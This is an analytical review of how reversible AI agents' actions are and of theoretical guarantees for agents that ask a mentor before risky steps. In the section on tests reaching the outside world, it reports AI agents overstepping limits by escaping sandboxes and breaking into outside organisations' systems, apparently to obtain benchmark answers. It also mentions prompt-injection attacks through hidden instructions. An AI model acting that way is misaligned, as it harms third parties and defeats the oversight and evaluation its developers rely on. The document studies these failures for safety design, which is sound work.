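- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as when a program deletes a file it has just created.
- *Compensable* actions have no inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. A program can follow a mistaken email with a correction.
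- *Irreversible* actions have no adequate remedy. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning method can avoid the need to compensate for it. After a conflicting irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new wishes at all. Both results follow directly from the definitions. In practice, a more capable model can make fewer mistakes, but it still can't unsend an email. To make mistakes easier to undo, engineers have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the job.

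Zhai and colleagues also designed a method that, when the user's wishes change, returns to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the new wishes and replans from there. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, it did about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools in this experiment were simulated, so the results don't show how often compensation works in practice.

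### Can You Undo It?

The most detailed attempt to check such claims is *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint by Waghmare and Sufi. They sorted 536 tools into five *reversibility classes*. The tools come from 20 software servers that agents can connect to through a common standard.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Share of the 536 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call has no outside effect | List the changes waiting to be saved | 62.1% |
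| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Save a new version of a program | 5.8% |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Create a database table | 3.4% |
| R3 | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Clear the list of changes waiting to be saved | 7.3% |
| R4 | Impossible | Run a command that alters a database | 21.5% |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the agent can restore it with its existing permissions, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The accompanying software requests human approval before any action in R2, R3 or R4, and it treats an unfamiliar tool as R4 unless trusted information about the tool supports a lower class.

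The share of irreversible tools is 27 times Anthropic's share of irreversible calls. The two studies use different definitions and look at different tools, so the ratio means little in itself, but it suggests that agents rarely use their most dangerous tools. Zhai and colleagues also claim that the share of compensable and irreversible tools sets a minimum for how many of an agent's calls will have unavoidable costs, but that would follow only if the agent used all its tools equally often.

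The labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. He gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. They rightly say that this doesn't measure accuracy, because the review was neither independent nor blind. But if a co-author of the scheme disagreed with about half the labels he rated, other people would probably disagree about them too. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

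Their experiments on recovery are more informative. In one, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring a *snapshot*, a copy saved before the agent's edit, erased both the agent's change and the colleague's in all four test files. A more careful method compared the snapshot with both later versions and removed only the agent's edit in all four files. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

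A similar problem arose with databases. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the other person's row. A test that only compares the database before the table was created and after it was deleted would count this as a perfect recovery.

In other cases, small details determined whether an action could be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. "Close the tab" therefore does not belong to a single reversibility class, because the result depends on the browser and the page.

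These tests were small, used artificial files, and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in general. They do show that an undo command is weak evidence that an action is recoverable.

### Agents that remember

Snapshots become harder to use when an agent keeps information from one job to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on such agents. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 deal with deleting it, and only 27 offer any form of rollback.

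Suppose an agent stores the wrong bank details for a supplier and then pays ten invoices. Correcting the stored details is easy, and Ding and colleagues call this internal rollback. Unwinding jobs the agent has only partly finished takes more work. Recovering money that has already left the account is hardest, and they report that research on reversing such outside effects is the rarest. The agent would also need a record of which payments relied on the wrong details, and most systems in their survey don't keep one.

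Similarly, deleting the original record doesn't remove the wrong details from a summary the agent has already written. The agent may use those details again next month.

The survey counts only research papers, and commercial products may do better. Replit, for example, had a working rollback in 2025. But the 27 works cover all three kinds of rollback, so even fewer address reversing an agent's effects on the outside world.

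### Asking before irreversible steps

If engineers can't make an action reversible, they can have a person approve it first. Anthropic's data suggest that approving every step is hard to sustain. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work.

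That shift makes sense for mistakes that the user can correct afterwards. It doesn't help with irreversible ones, because interrupting an agent after it has emailed a customer is too late. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, but an agent could ask for approval only before irreversible calls. If only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's own data, that would mean one approval request for every 125 calls.

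The agent's software has to recognise the irreversible calls, and it will request approval far more often if it errs on the side of caution. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two existing benchmarks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

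The other 949 runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 of them the attack succeeded and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible. A simple rule requiring the agent to ask the user before every change would have stopped it at that action in 18 cases. Their own rules would have stopped it in all 29, with only nine more requests than the simple rule across the ordinary runs. All 11 extra cases involved fetching a web page, which looks like harmless reading but can pass information to whoever runs the page. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these calls as ordinary reading, their rules would have stopped the agent in only 18 cases. This supports the point about medical records, that a call can do lasting damage without changing anything. We can't tell from the recordings what would have happened after each pause, or whether the user would have refused.

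Blocking changes can itself lower performance. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for a way to undo each proposed change and blocks the change if it finds none that is good enough. They used six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The airline score rose from 0.29 to 0.47 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model in the test.

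One plausible explanation is that a weak model's irreversible actions are often wrong, so refusing them helps, while a strong model's are often what the customer asked for. Kang and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but say their data don't establish it. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harm, so a refusal that prevented a disaster might have counted as a failure.

### When tests reach the outside world

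In 2026, it became clear that the recoverability assumption can fail during testing and training, where engineers rely on it most. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers.

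Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the benchmark or a similar one. It found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or software packages. The agents had enough access to do more damage, so the outcome was probably mild largely because of what they were looking for. Nobody can reverse the disclosure of the five datasets, but if they contained answers, the benchmark's owners can undo that part of the damage, with some effort, by writing new questions.

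Cleaning up also depends on knowing what happened. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive chose to make these requests instead of suing.

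Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents from Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments in July and August and reached the systems of real organisations. By mid-October, Anthropic had disclosed at least four intrusions in 2026, according to Khaleej Times. How much a company can repair after such an escape depends on what the agent did. For example, if an agent published harmful software during a test, taking the software offline would stop it from spreading, but anyone who had already run it would still have to find out what it had done.

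Other cases have come to light since the summer. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. It also reports that in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). The article is a secondary source, so that figure is less certain than the companies' own disclosures.

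On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these cases public. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) also reports an allegation of at least 80 incidents. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't always mean it attacked anyone. The number of tests isn't public, so we can't calculate a rate. An earlier lawsuit seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says that suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

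The California complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before a person stepped in. If this account is accurate, an error that becomes permanent after an hour would have become permanent even though OpenAI had noticed it in time to act.

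The September episode came after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. In its 26 August account of the July incident, the company had said it was strengthening security with more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* also reports OpenAI's statement that the July incident didn't affect customer data or commercial services. That presumably refers to OpenAI's own customers, since Hugging Face says five of its customers' datasets were accessed.

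As in the bandit model of a medical trial, the learner's record does not include the harm in these incidents. If engineers reset the sandbox after an agent has broken into another company, the next episode starts as the theory requires, but the reset does not undo the other company's losses.

### Most actions or most of the harm?

This evidence could mean that recoverability is a good approximation, because people can correct nearly everything that agents do. It could also mean that the approximation leaves out the cases that matter, because the few exceptions cause most of the harm.

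Suppose 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, and the agent makes mistakes equally often on reversible and irreversible calls. Then the share of expected harm that comes from irreversible calls depends only on how many times worse an irreversible mistake is, on average, than a reversible one.

| How much worse an irreversible mistake is | Share of expected harm from irreversible calls |
|---|---|
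| 10 times | 7% |
| 124 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 89% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.99% |

For an office agent whose typical irreversible mistake is a badly worded email, the factor is plausibly below 124, and most of the harm may come from ordinary errors that waste people's time. For a system that drives or treats patients, the factor is probably far above 124, because the worst irreversible mistakes are deaths. Safeguards such as approval requests raise this threshold. If they prevent nine out of ten irreversible mistakes, those mistakes have to be 1,240 times worse than ordinary errors to account for half of the harm.

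The record of software agents so far fits the more optimistic reading better than the headlines suggest. Lemkin got his data back. In the 2026 intrusions, agents read confidential data and companies had to investigate and secure their systems, but the reports describe no deaths or permanent destruction of important data.

There are good reasons not to rely on that record. It is short, so the absence of disasters is weak evidence about rare ones. It also includes only what somebody noticed, and the Indian organisations noticed nothing. The 0.8% is also less reassuring once disclosures are considered, because the kind of classification that produced it may count a call that reads a confidential record as reversible, or as having no effect.

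Anthropic expects agents to spread from software engineering into fields where mistakes are more serious. If that happens, irreversible calls could account for a growing share of the harm even if they remain 0.8% of all calls.

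## What can be guaranteed without the assumption?

A learner that can't undo its mistakes needs to learn what is dangerous without trying it. It can ask someone who knows, start from a policy that is already safe, or rule out most possible worlds in advance. Each option replaces the assumption that mistakes are recoverable with a different assumption. The most general guarantees so far come from two papers by Plaut and his co-authors, in which an agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unfamiliar. Both papers allow unrecoverable mistakes but still assume that rewards are bounded between 0 and 1.

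### A product of chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (ICML 2025) measure success by the product of the payoffs μ(x, a), where x is the input and a is the action. Each payoff is conditional on no catastrophe having happened yet, so the product is the agent's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, even if the risks at different steps depend on each other.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, because a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, regret is

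R = μ(x₁, m(x₁)) · … · μ(x_T, m(x_T)) − μ(x₁, a₁) · … · μ(x_T, a_T)

The agent aims for subconstant regret, even in the worst case, while asking the mentor for help on a share of time steps that goes to zero as T grows. It could easily meet the first goal alone by always asking, which gives zero regret, or the second alone by never asking.

In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues instead compare the logarithms of the two products. This turns each product into a sum, but regret becomes infinite if the agent takes an action certain to cause a catastrophe when the mentor would have been safe.

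Both versions of the product have the drawback of counting all catastrophes equally. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a 1% chance of wrecking itself and a 0.9% chance of killing a pedestrian. The payoffs are 0.99 and 0.991, so the objective favours risking the pedestrian. Designers who care about the difference would have to reserve the word "catastrophe" for the worse outcome or add a separate score for severity.

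### Advice that carries over

A mentor is of little use if every answer applies to only one input, because the agent may never see the same input twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume *local generalization*, which means that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|

The left side compares the action the mentor would take in x with the action the mentor would take in x′, when both are taken in x. Suppose L = 1 and the mentor has told the robot to take the bridge at x′ = 0.30. If the robot follows that advice at x = 0.32, its chance of catastrophe is at most 0.02 higher than if it had asked the mentor again.

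This condition allows danger to change abruptly. If ice makes every route a hundred times riskier, the inequality can still hold as long as the mentor's advice from just before the ice remains nearly as good as advice given afterward.

Local generalization is still not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

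For example, suppose inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and we divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has a risk that rises from 0 at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, with an average of 1 in 40,000. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe. This satisfies local generalization with L = 1.

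Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and there the agent can only guess. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of getting through the run is about

e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or 1 in 77,000. No single action was very dangerous. If we added up the risks instead of multiplying the payoffs, regret would be 11.25 in a million steps, which is excellent by the usual standard of average regret.

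The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and every input in advance. The agent fails because the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about any other.

### Mentors the agent can learn to predict

The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn. Learning theorists have two standard measures of simplicity for policies that choose between two actions.

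The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. Suppose every policy in the class has the form "go out if the snow is shallower than c". For one depth of snow, some values of c lead to going out and others to staying home. For two depths, no value of c leads to going out in the deeper snow and staying home in the shallower, so the VC dimension is 1.

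The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing each input based on what has happened so far. For the snow rules it is infinite, because the adversary can always choose a depth halfway between the deepest snow known to be safe and the shallowest known to be unsafe, then declare the learner's guess wrong. If the robot rounds depths to whole centimetres, up to a metre, the adversary can force only six mistakes.

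Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can achieve both goals in either of two cases:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension.
- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smooth*. The adversary then chooses only a distribution for each input, and can't make any range of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution would. This stops it from hitting an ever-narrower gap in the learner's knowledge.

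These are also the conditions under which ordinary online learning works when catastrophes are impossible. So in principle, catastrophic risk doesn't prevent learning when the agent has a mentor and local generalization. The result doesn't cover the construction behind the negative theorem, because that construction's VC dimension grows without limit as the run gets longer.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

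The algorithm combines a standard method called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy, with a test for unfamiliar inputs. If the class has infinitely many policies, Hedge uses a finite set that approximates them. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks a candidate policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and notes the action that policy proposes.
2. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor regardless and reduces the weight of every policy that disagreed with the answer.
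3. It looks for the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is further away than a fixed radius, it asks the mentor and records the answer.
4. If the recorded input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the harm from each one. If the recorded input is within the radius, local generalization limits the added risk to L times the radius. The test considers only answers that match the proposed action. So if the robot proposes to cross the canal at a place where the mentor has only said to wait, it asks the mentor, even if it has many answers from nearby.

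For one-dimensional inputs and a run of a million steps, the paper's formulas give a radius of 0.0001 and p = 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. With L = 1, each adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1%. For a run of a billion steps, the radius shrinks to a millionth and p falls to about 0.03. The agent then makes about 1,000 mistakes, which together add at most about 0.1% to the risk. Total regret can fall as the run gets longer because the agent chooses a smaller radius for a longer run, which reduces the risk per mistake by more than the number of mistakes grows.

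For n-dimensional inputs, total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again without constants and logarithms.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful. For example, a robot that never leaves the depot may avoid every crash. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answer this question in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a proof made up of three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

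The proof starts with an ordinary learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. In the first reduction, the learner sees that action on only about k randomly chosen steps out of T. On average, it then makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as it would make in k steps with full feedback. For example, a learner that makes at most 6 mistakes with full feedback makes at most 600 on average if it sees the mentor's action on one step in 100.

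The second reduction adds the distance test. With L = 1 and a radius of 0.00001, those 600 mistakes add at most 0.006 to the total risk. This requires extra queries, because the agent has to ask until it has nearby answers for most of the inputs it meets.

The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. It splits the agent's regret into two parts:

- how much more reward the mentor earns on its own path than its actions would earn in the states the agent reaches
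- how much more reward the mentor's actions would earn in those states than the agent's actions do

The second part is small because the agent usually copies the mentor and otherwise acts almost as well. Irreversible mistakes matter in the first part. Local generalization now also applies to the probabilities of the next state, so a mistake shifts them by at most L times the radius. At worst, the shifted probability leads to a trap where the agent loses 1 point at every later step. If all the shifts in a million steps add up to 0.006, the agent loses at most about 6,000 points on average. In general, regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times the total risk the agent adds. If that risk goes to zero as T grows, regret is sublinear.

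This argument works because the agent never uses the payoffs, so the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of reaching any set of states. At the fork in Heaven or Hell, the agent has no earlier answer to rely on, so it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

In the final theorem, regret and the number of queries are both of order

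T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the dimension of the state. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

A sublinear bound can still grow almost linearly. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, and a million steps give a bound of about 32,000 before constants and logarithms. For n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and the bound for the same run is about 534,000. An agent can lose at most a million points in that run, so the guarantee would allow it to lose more than half of them. With the factor of ln T included, the bound exceeds a million, and it doesn't fall below T, the most the agent could lose in T steps, until about 10^44 steps.

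The algorithm deliberately asks the mentor at random on about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) of its T steps, so the limit on queries is not just a loose upper bound. With ten dimensions (n = 10) and a million steps, the mentor would have to answer at least 53% of the time. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but the share of steps with random questions falls to 10% only in a run of 10^22 steps.

The exponent comes from the number of dimensions, as in Liaw and Plaut's bound, not from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for MDPs with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded mentor decisions at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the space by asking the mentor.

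### An advisor who never enters a trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) avoids the problem of dimension by assuming finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

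The agent works in intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which can't lead into a trap because the advisor never enters one. Otherwise the agent delegates, and the advisor acts in its place.

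Let a be 1 minus the discount factor, so that 1/a is roughly the number of steps that matter. Regret is then of order a^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order a^(−1/4). With a horizon of a million steps, regret is about 32,000 points and there are about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. That is far fewer delegations than the 534,000 questions, but the worst-case constant grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. If we ignore the other constants, the regret bound is informative only for horizons longer than N^6 steps, which is a million for 10 hypotheses and 10^18 for 1,000.

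Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, because its performance is guaranteed relative to the best policy. The guarantee holds even if the advisor acts optimally only one time in a hundred, as long as the advisor acts safely the rest of the time. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with the mentor.

The requirement of perfect safety is harder to meet. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) concedes that a similar condition is unrealistic for humans, since it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. She adds that the model is therefore unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes that humans can't prevent themselves.

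### Pessimism about unfamiliar worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows almost any environment, including ones that never return to the same state. Its agent considers a countable set of possible worlds, which must include the real one, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable worlds until their total probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

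Suppose the robot assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 to four worlds. Crossing the frozen canal is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 in the third, where the ice is thin. The bridge is worth at least 0.5 in all three. With β = 0.95, the robot considers these three worlds and takes the bridge, because the worst case for crossing the ice is 0.1. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first two, where crossing the ice is worth at least 0.8. If the bridge is worth 0.6 in both, the robot crosses the ice.

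Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent lets a mentor act when a random sample from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could do much better than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

They also prove a safety result that doesn't require a list of dangers. For any event of limited complexity, the designer can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent is never the first to cause that event. For example, if no robot has ever fallen into a nearby canal, the agent probably won't be the first, even if its designers never thought of the canal. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may also avoid a useful action that nobody has tried.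 And once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer covers it.

Nobody could run this agent as defined, because computing its beliefs is intractable for a set of worlds large enough to make the assumption safe. The results also don't establish how long learning takes.

### Trial runs and spare safety

According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the agent ask for *roll-outs*, which are trial runs from its current state. Their regret bound depends on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be. At worst, both regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T. Roll-outs are easy to provide in a simulator but difficult to provide for a robot already on the ice.

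Another approach uses *constrained MDPs*, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost within a limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two algorithms, by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024), that respect such a limit without knowing in advance which actions are costly. The agent has to start with a policy that is safe with *slack*, meaning its cost is strictly below the limit.

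Suppose the limit is an average cost of 10 per episode, the known policy costs 6, and an untested policy could cost up to 100. The agent can try the untested policy in a fraction q of episodes if

6 · (1 − q) + 100 · q ≤ 10

so q can be at most about 4%. With no slack it would be 0, and with no upper limit on the cost it would also be 0. These algorithms also need to observe the safety costs and to start again regularly, so they still depend on resets.

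| Method | What replaces recoverability | Guarantee | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor, safety only | A mentor, local generalization and a learnable class of policies | The chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's | Added risk: T^(−1/(2n+1)); queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Asking a mentor in an MDP | The same | Average reward approaches the mentor's | Regret and queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
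| Delegation | An advisor who never enters a trap, and a finite list of hypotheses | Average reward approaches the best possible | Regret: a^(−3/4); delegations: a^(−1/4) |
| Pessimism | A mentor, and a set of possible worlds that includes the real one | Value at least approaches the mentor's; the agent is probably never the first to cause a given event | No rate; intractable |
| Roll-outs | Trial runs from the current state | Regret that depends on how bad an irreversible action can be | Linear in T at worst |
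| Constrained MDPs | A known safe policy with slack (resets remain) | The safety limit holds during learning | Less slack allows less exploration |

### Is the mentor available, fast and safe enough?

All the models with a mentor let the agent use the mentor's action in the same step that it asks. On the road, a step may last less than a second. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A mentor who needed six seconds to look up, understand the scene and respond would have been too late, even if the car had asked as soon as it detected her.

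One mentor may also have to serve many agents. Suppose 1,000 robots each make one decision a second and ask about one decision in 1,000, so that together they ask one question a second. If each answer takes ten seconds, ten mentors can just keep up. But the first snowfall is unfamiliar to every robot, and if they all ask at once, the last one waits almost 17 minutes for an answer. Answers are therefore likely to be slowest when the most robots need them.

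The guarantee is also limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through a million steps without one is about 37%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this limit. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

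A mentor who starts out good may get worse over time. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a 1983 argument by Bainbridge that automation weakens the skills and attention people need when it fails. In the theorems, a falling number of questions counts as success, but fewer questions also give the mentor less practice, and the remaining ones are about unfamiliar situations. The models don't include this effect, because they assume the mentor's policy is fixed.

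Asking a mentor "What would you do here?" is safer than asking for approval of a complicated plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never carry out. In all of these theorems the agent asks what the mentor would do, while software agents mostly ask for approval.

Some systems will have no mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people become more careful about what they eat after serious food poisoning. Their current model does not allow for such experiences.

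### Does similarity track danger?

Local generalization can fail if two situations look alike but call for different actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, that would usually have a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a bad measure of similarity. They say that a better encoding of the situation would place the two spots far apart.

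This makes the assumption easier to satisfy but harder to check, because whoever builds such an encoding already has to know where the right action changes. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs only the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant answer, not the encoding itself. That is a weaker requirement, but the distance still has to be the one under which local generalization holds, so much of the difficulty shifts to building the detector that measures it. They concede that the algorithm needs a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, that nobody has one, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

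Sharp thresholds also weaken the bound on added risk, as they do in Liaw and Plaut's model. They require a large L, and the bound grows in proportion to L.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's policy could make catastrophe certain, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that no agent can do this in general while rarely asking for help, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

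### Experiments with agents that ask or pause

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network asks for help with unfamiliar images. They trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits. Ten of its actions each name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25, so it works like a request for help. Choosing it makes sense whenever the network is less than 25% sure of its best guess.

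They then showed the network pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. A policy that chose the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help less than 2% of the time. The network had learned to recognise digits, but its training had not made it less confident when an image showed something else.

The paper's remedy is to train many networks on the same digits from different random starting points. Their predictions agree on digits but tend to differ on boots. Suppose three of them predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for calling a boot a 7. The average is 0.37, which is higher than the 0.25 reward for asking for help, so an agent that uses the average will guess. An agent that uses the lowest prediction, 0.1, will ask for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a more flexible rule that samples N networks and averages the k lowest predictions. They report that the agent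 behaved cautiously on all their tasks, including a simple driving task, without being told which action was safe, and that it was more cautious when k was small compared with N.

This is encouraging evidence that a system can learn when to ask, but the tasks are simple and the method covers only uncertainty about rewards. It assumes the agent knows where its actions lead, which is often the uncertain part of an irreversible decision.

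Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that ordinary tests discourage language-model agents from stopping. They cite work showing that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. A developer who optimises for such a score has no reason to build an agent that stops.

Their alternative is a guard that pauses the agent before a tool call if required information is missing, the agent can't confirm the state of the system, or nobody has authorised the action. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", for example, the guard makes the agent ask which Sarah, how much and why. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the guard blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the action was authorised.

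Such a guard is clearly worth having, but it falls far short of what the theorems guarantee. If an agent attempts one hazardous action a day and the guard blocks 90% of them, the chance that at least one gets through within 30 days is 96%. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a million hazardous attempts would require a guard that misses no more than one in 100 million.

### Is doing nothing safe?

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on unfamiliar inputs and needs no mentor, but it assumes that abstaining always earns 0. A guard that pauses an agent relies on a similar assumption, that pausing does little harm beyond the lost time.

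A car on a freeway can't safely do nothing. At 30 metres a second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. If it stops steering and braking, it covers 150 metres in those 5 seconds. Its default therefore has to be a manoeuvre such as pulling over, which it must carry out correctly even though the conditions are unfamiliar. Stopping in a live lane could also cause a crash. In a car park at walking pace, braking to a halt is nearly always safe, so whether a default is safe depends on where the car is.

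In medicine, withholding treatment can also be dangerous. Suppose an infection kills 20 of every 100 untreated patients, while a drug cures it but kills 2 of every 100 patients who take it. A system that withholds the drug from every unfamiliar patient causes 18 more deaths per 100 of these patients than one that gives it. But for a mild rash, waiting a day for a doctor is almost harmless.

Small risks of inaction also add up. In Liaw and Plaut's model with Cauchy inputs, about 46,000 of a million inputs fall outside the trusted region, and the algorithm abstains on them. It treats these abstentions as harmless, but if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 37%.

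Software agents are the easiest case for pausing, because a task like paying an invoice can usually wait an hour. But pausing in the middle of a job can be worse than finishing it or never starting. If an agent takes money out of one account and stops before paying it into another, the customer has neither the money nor the purchase. The safest time to pause is therefore before the agent changes anything.

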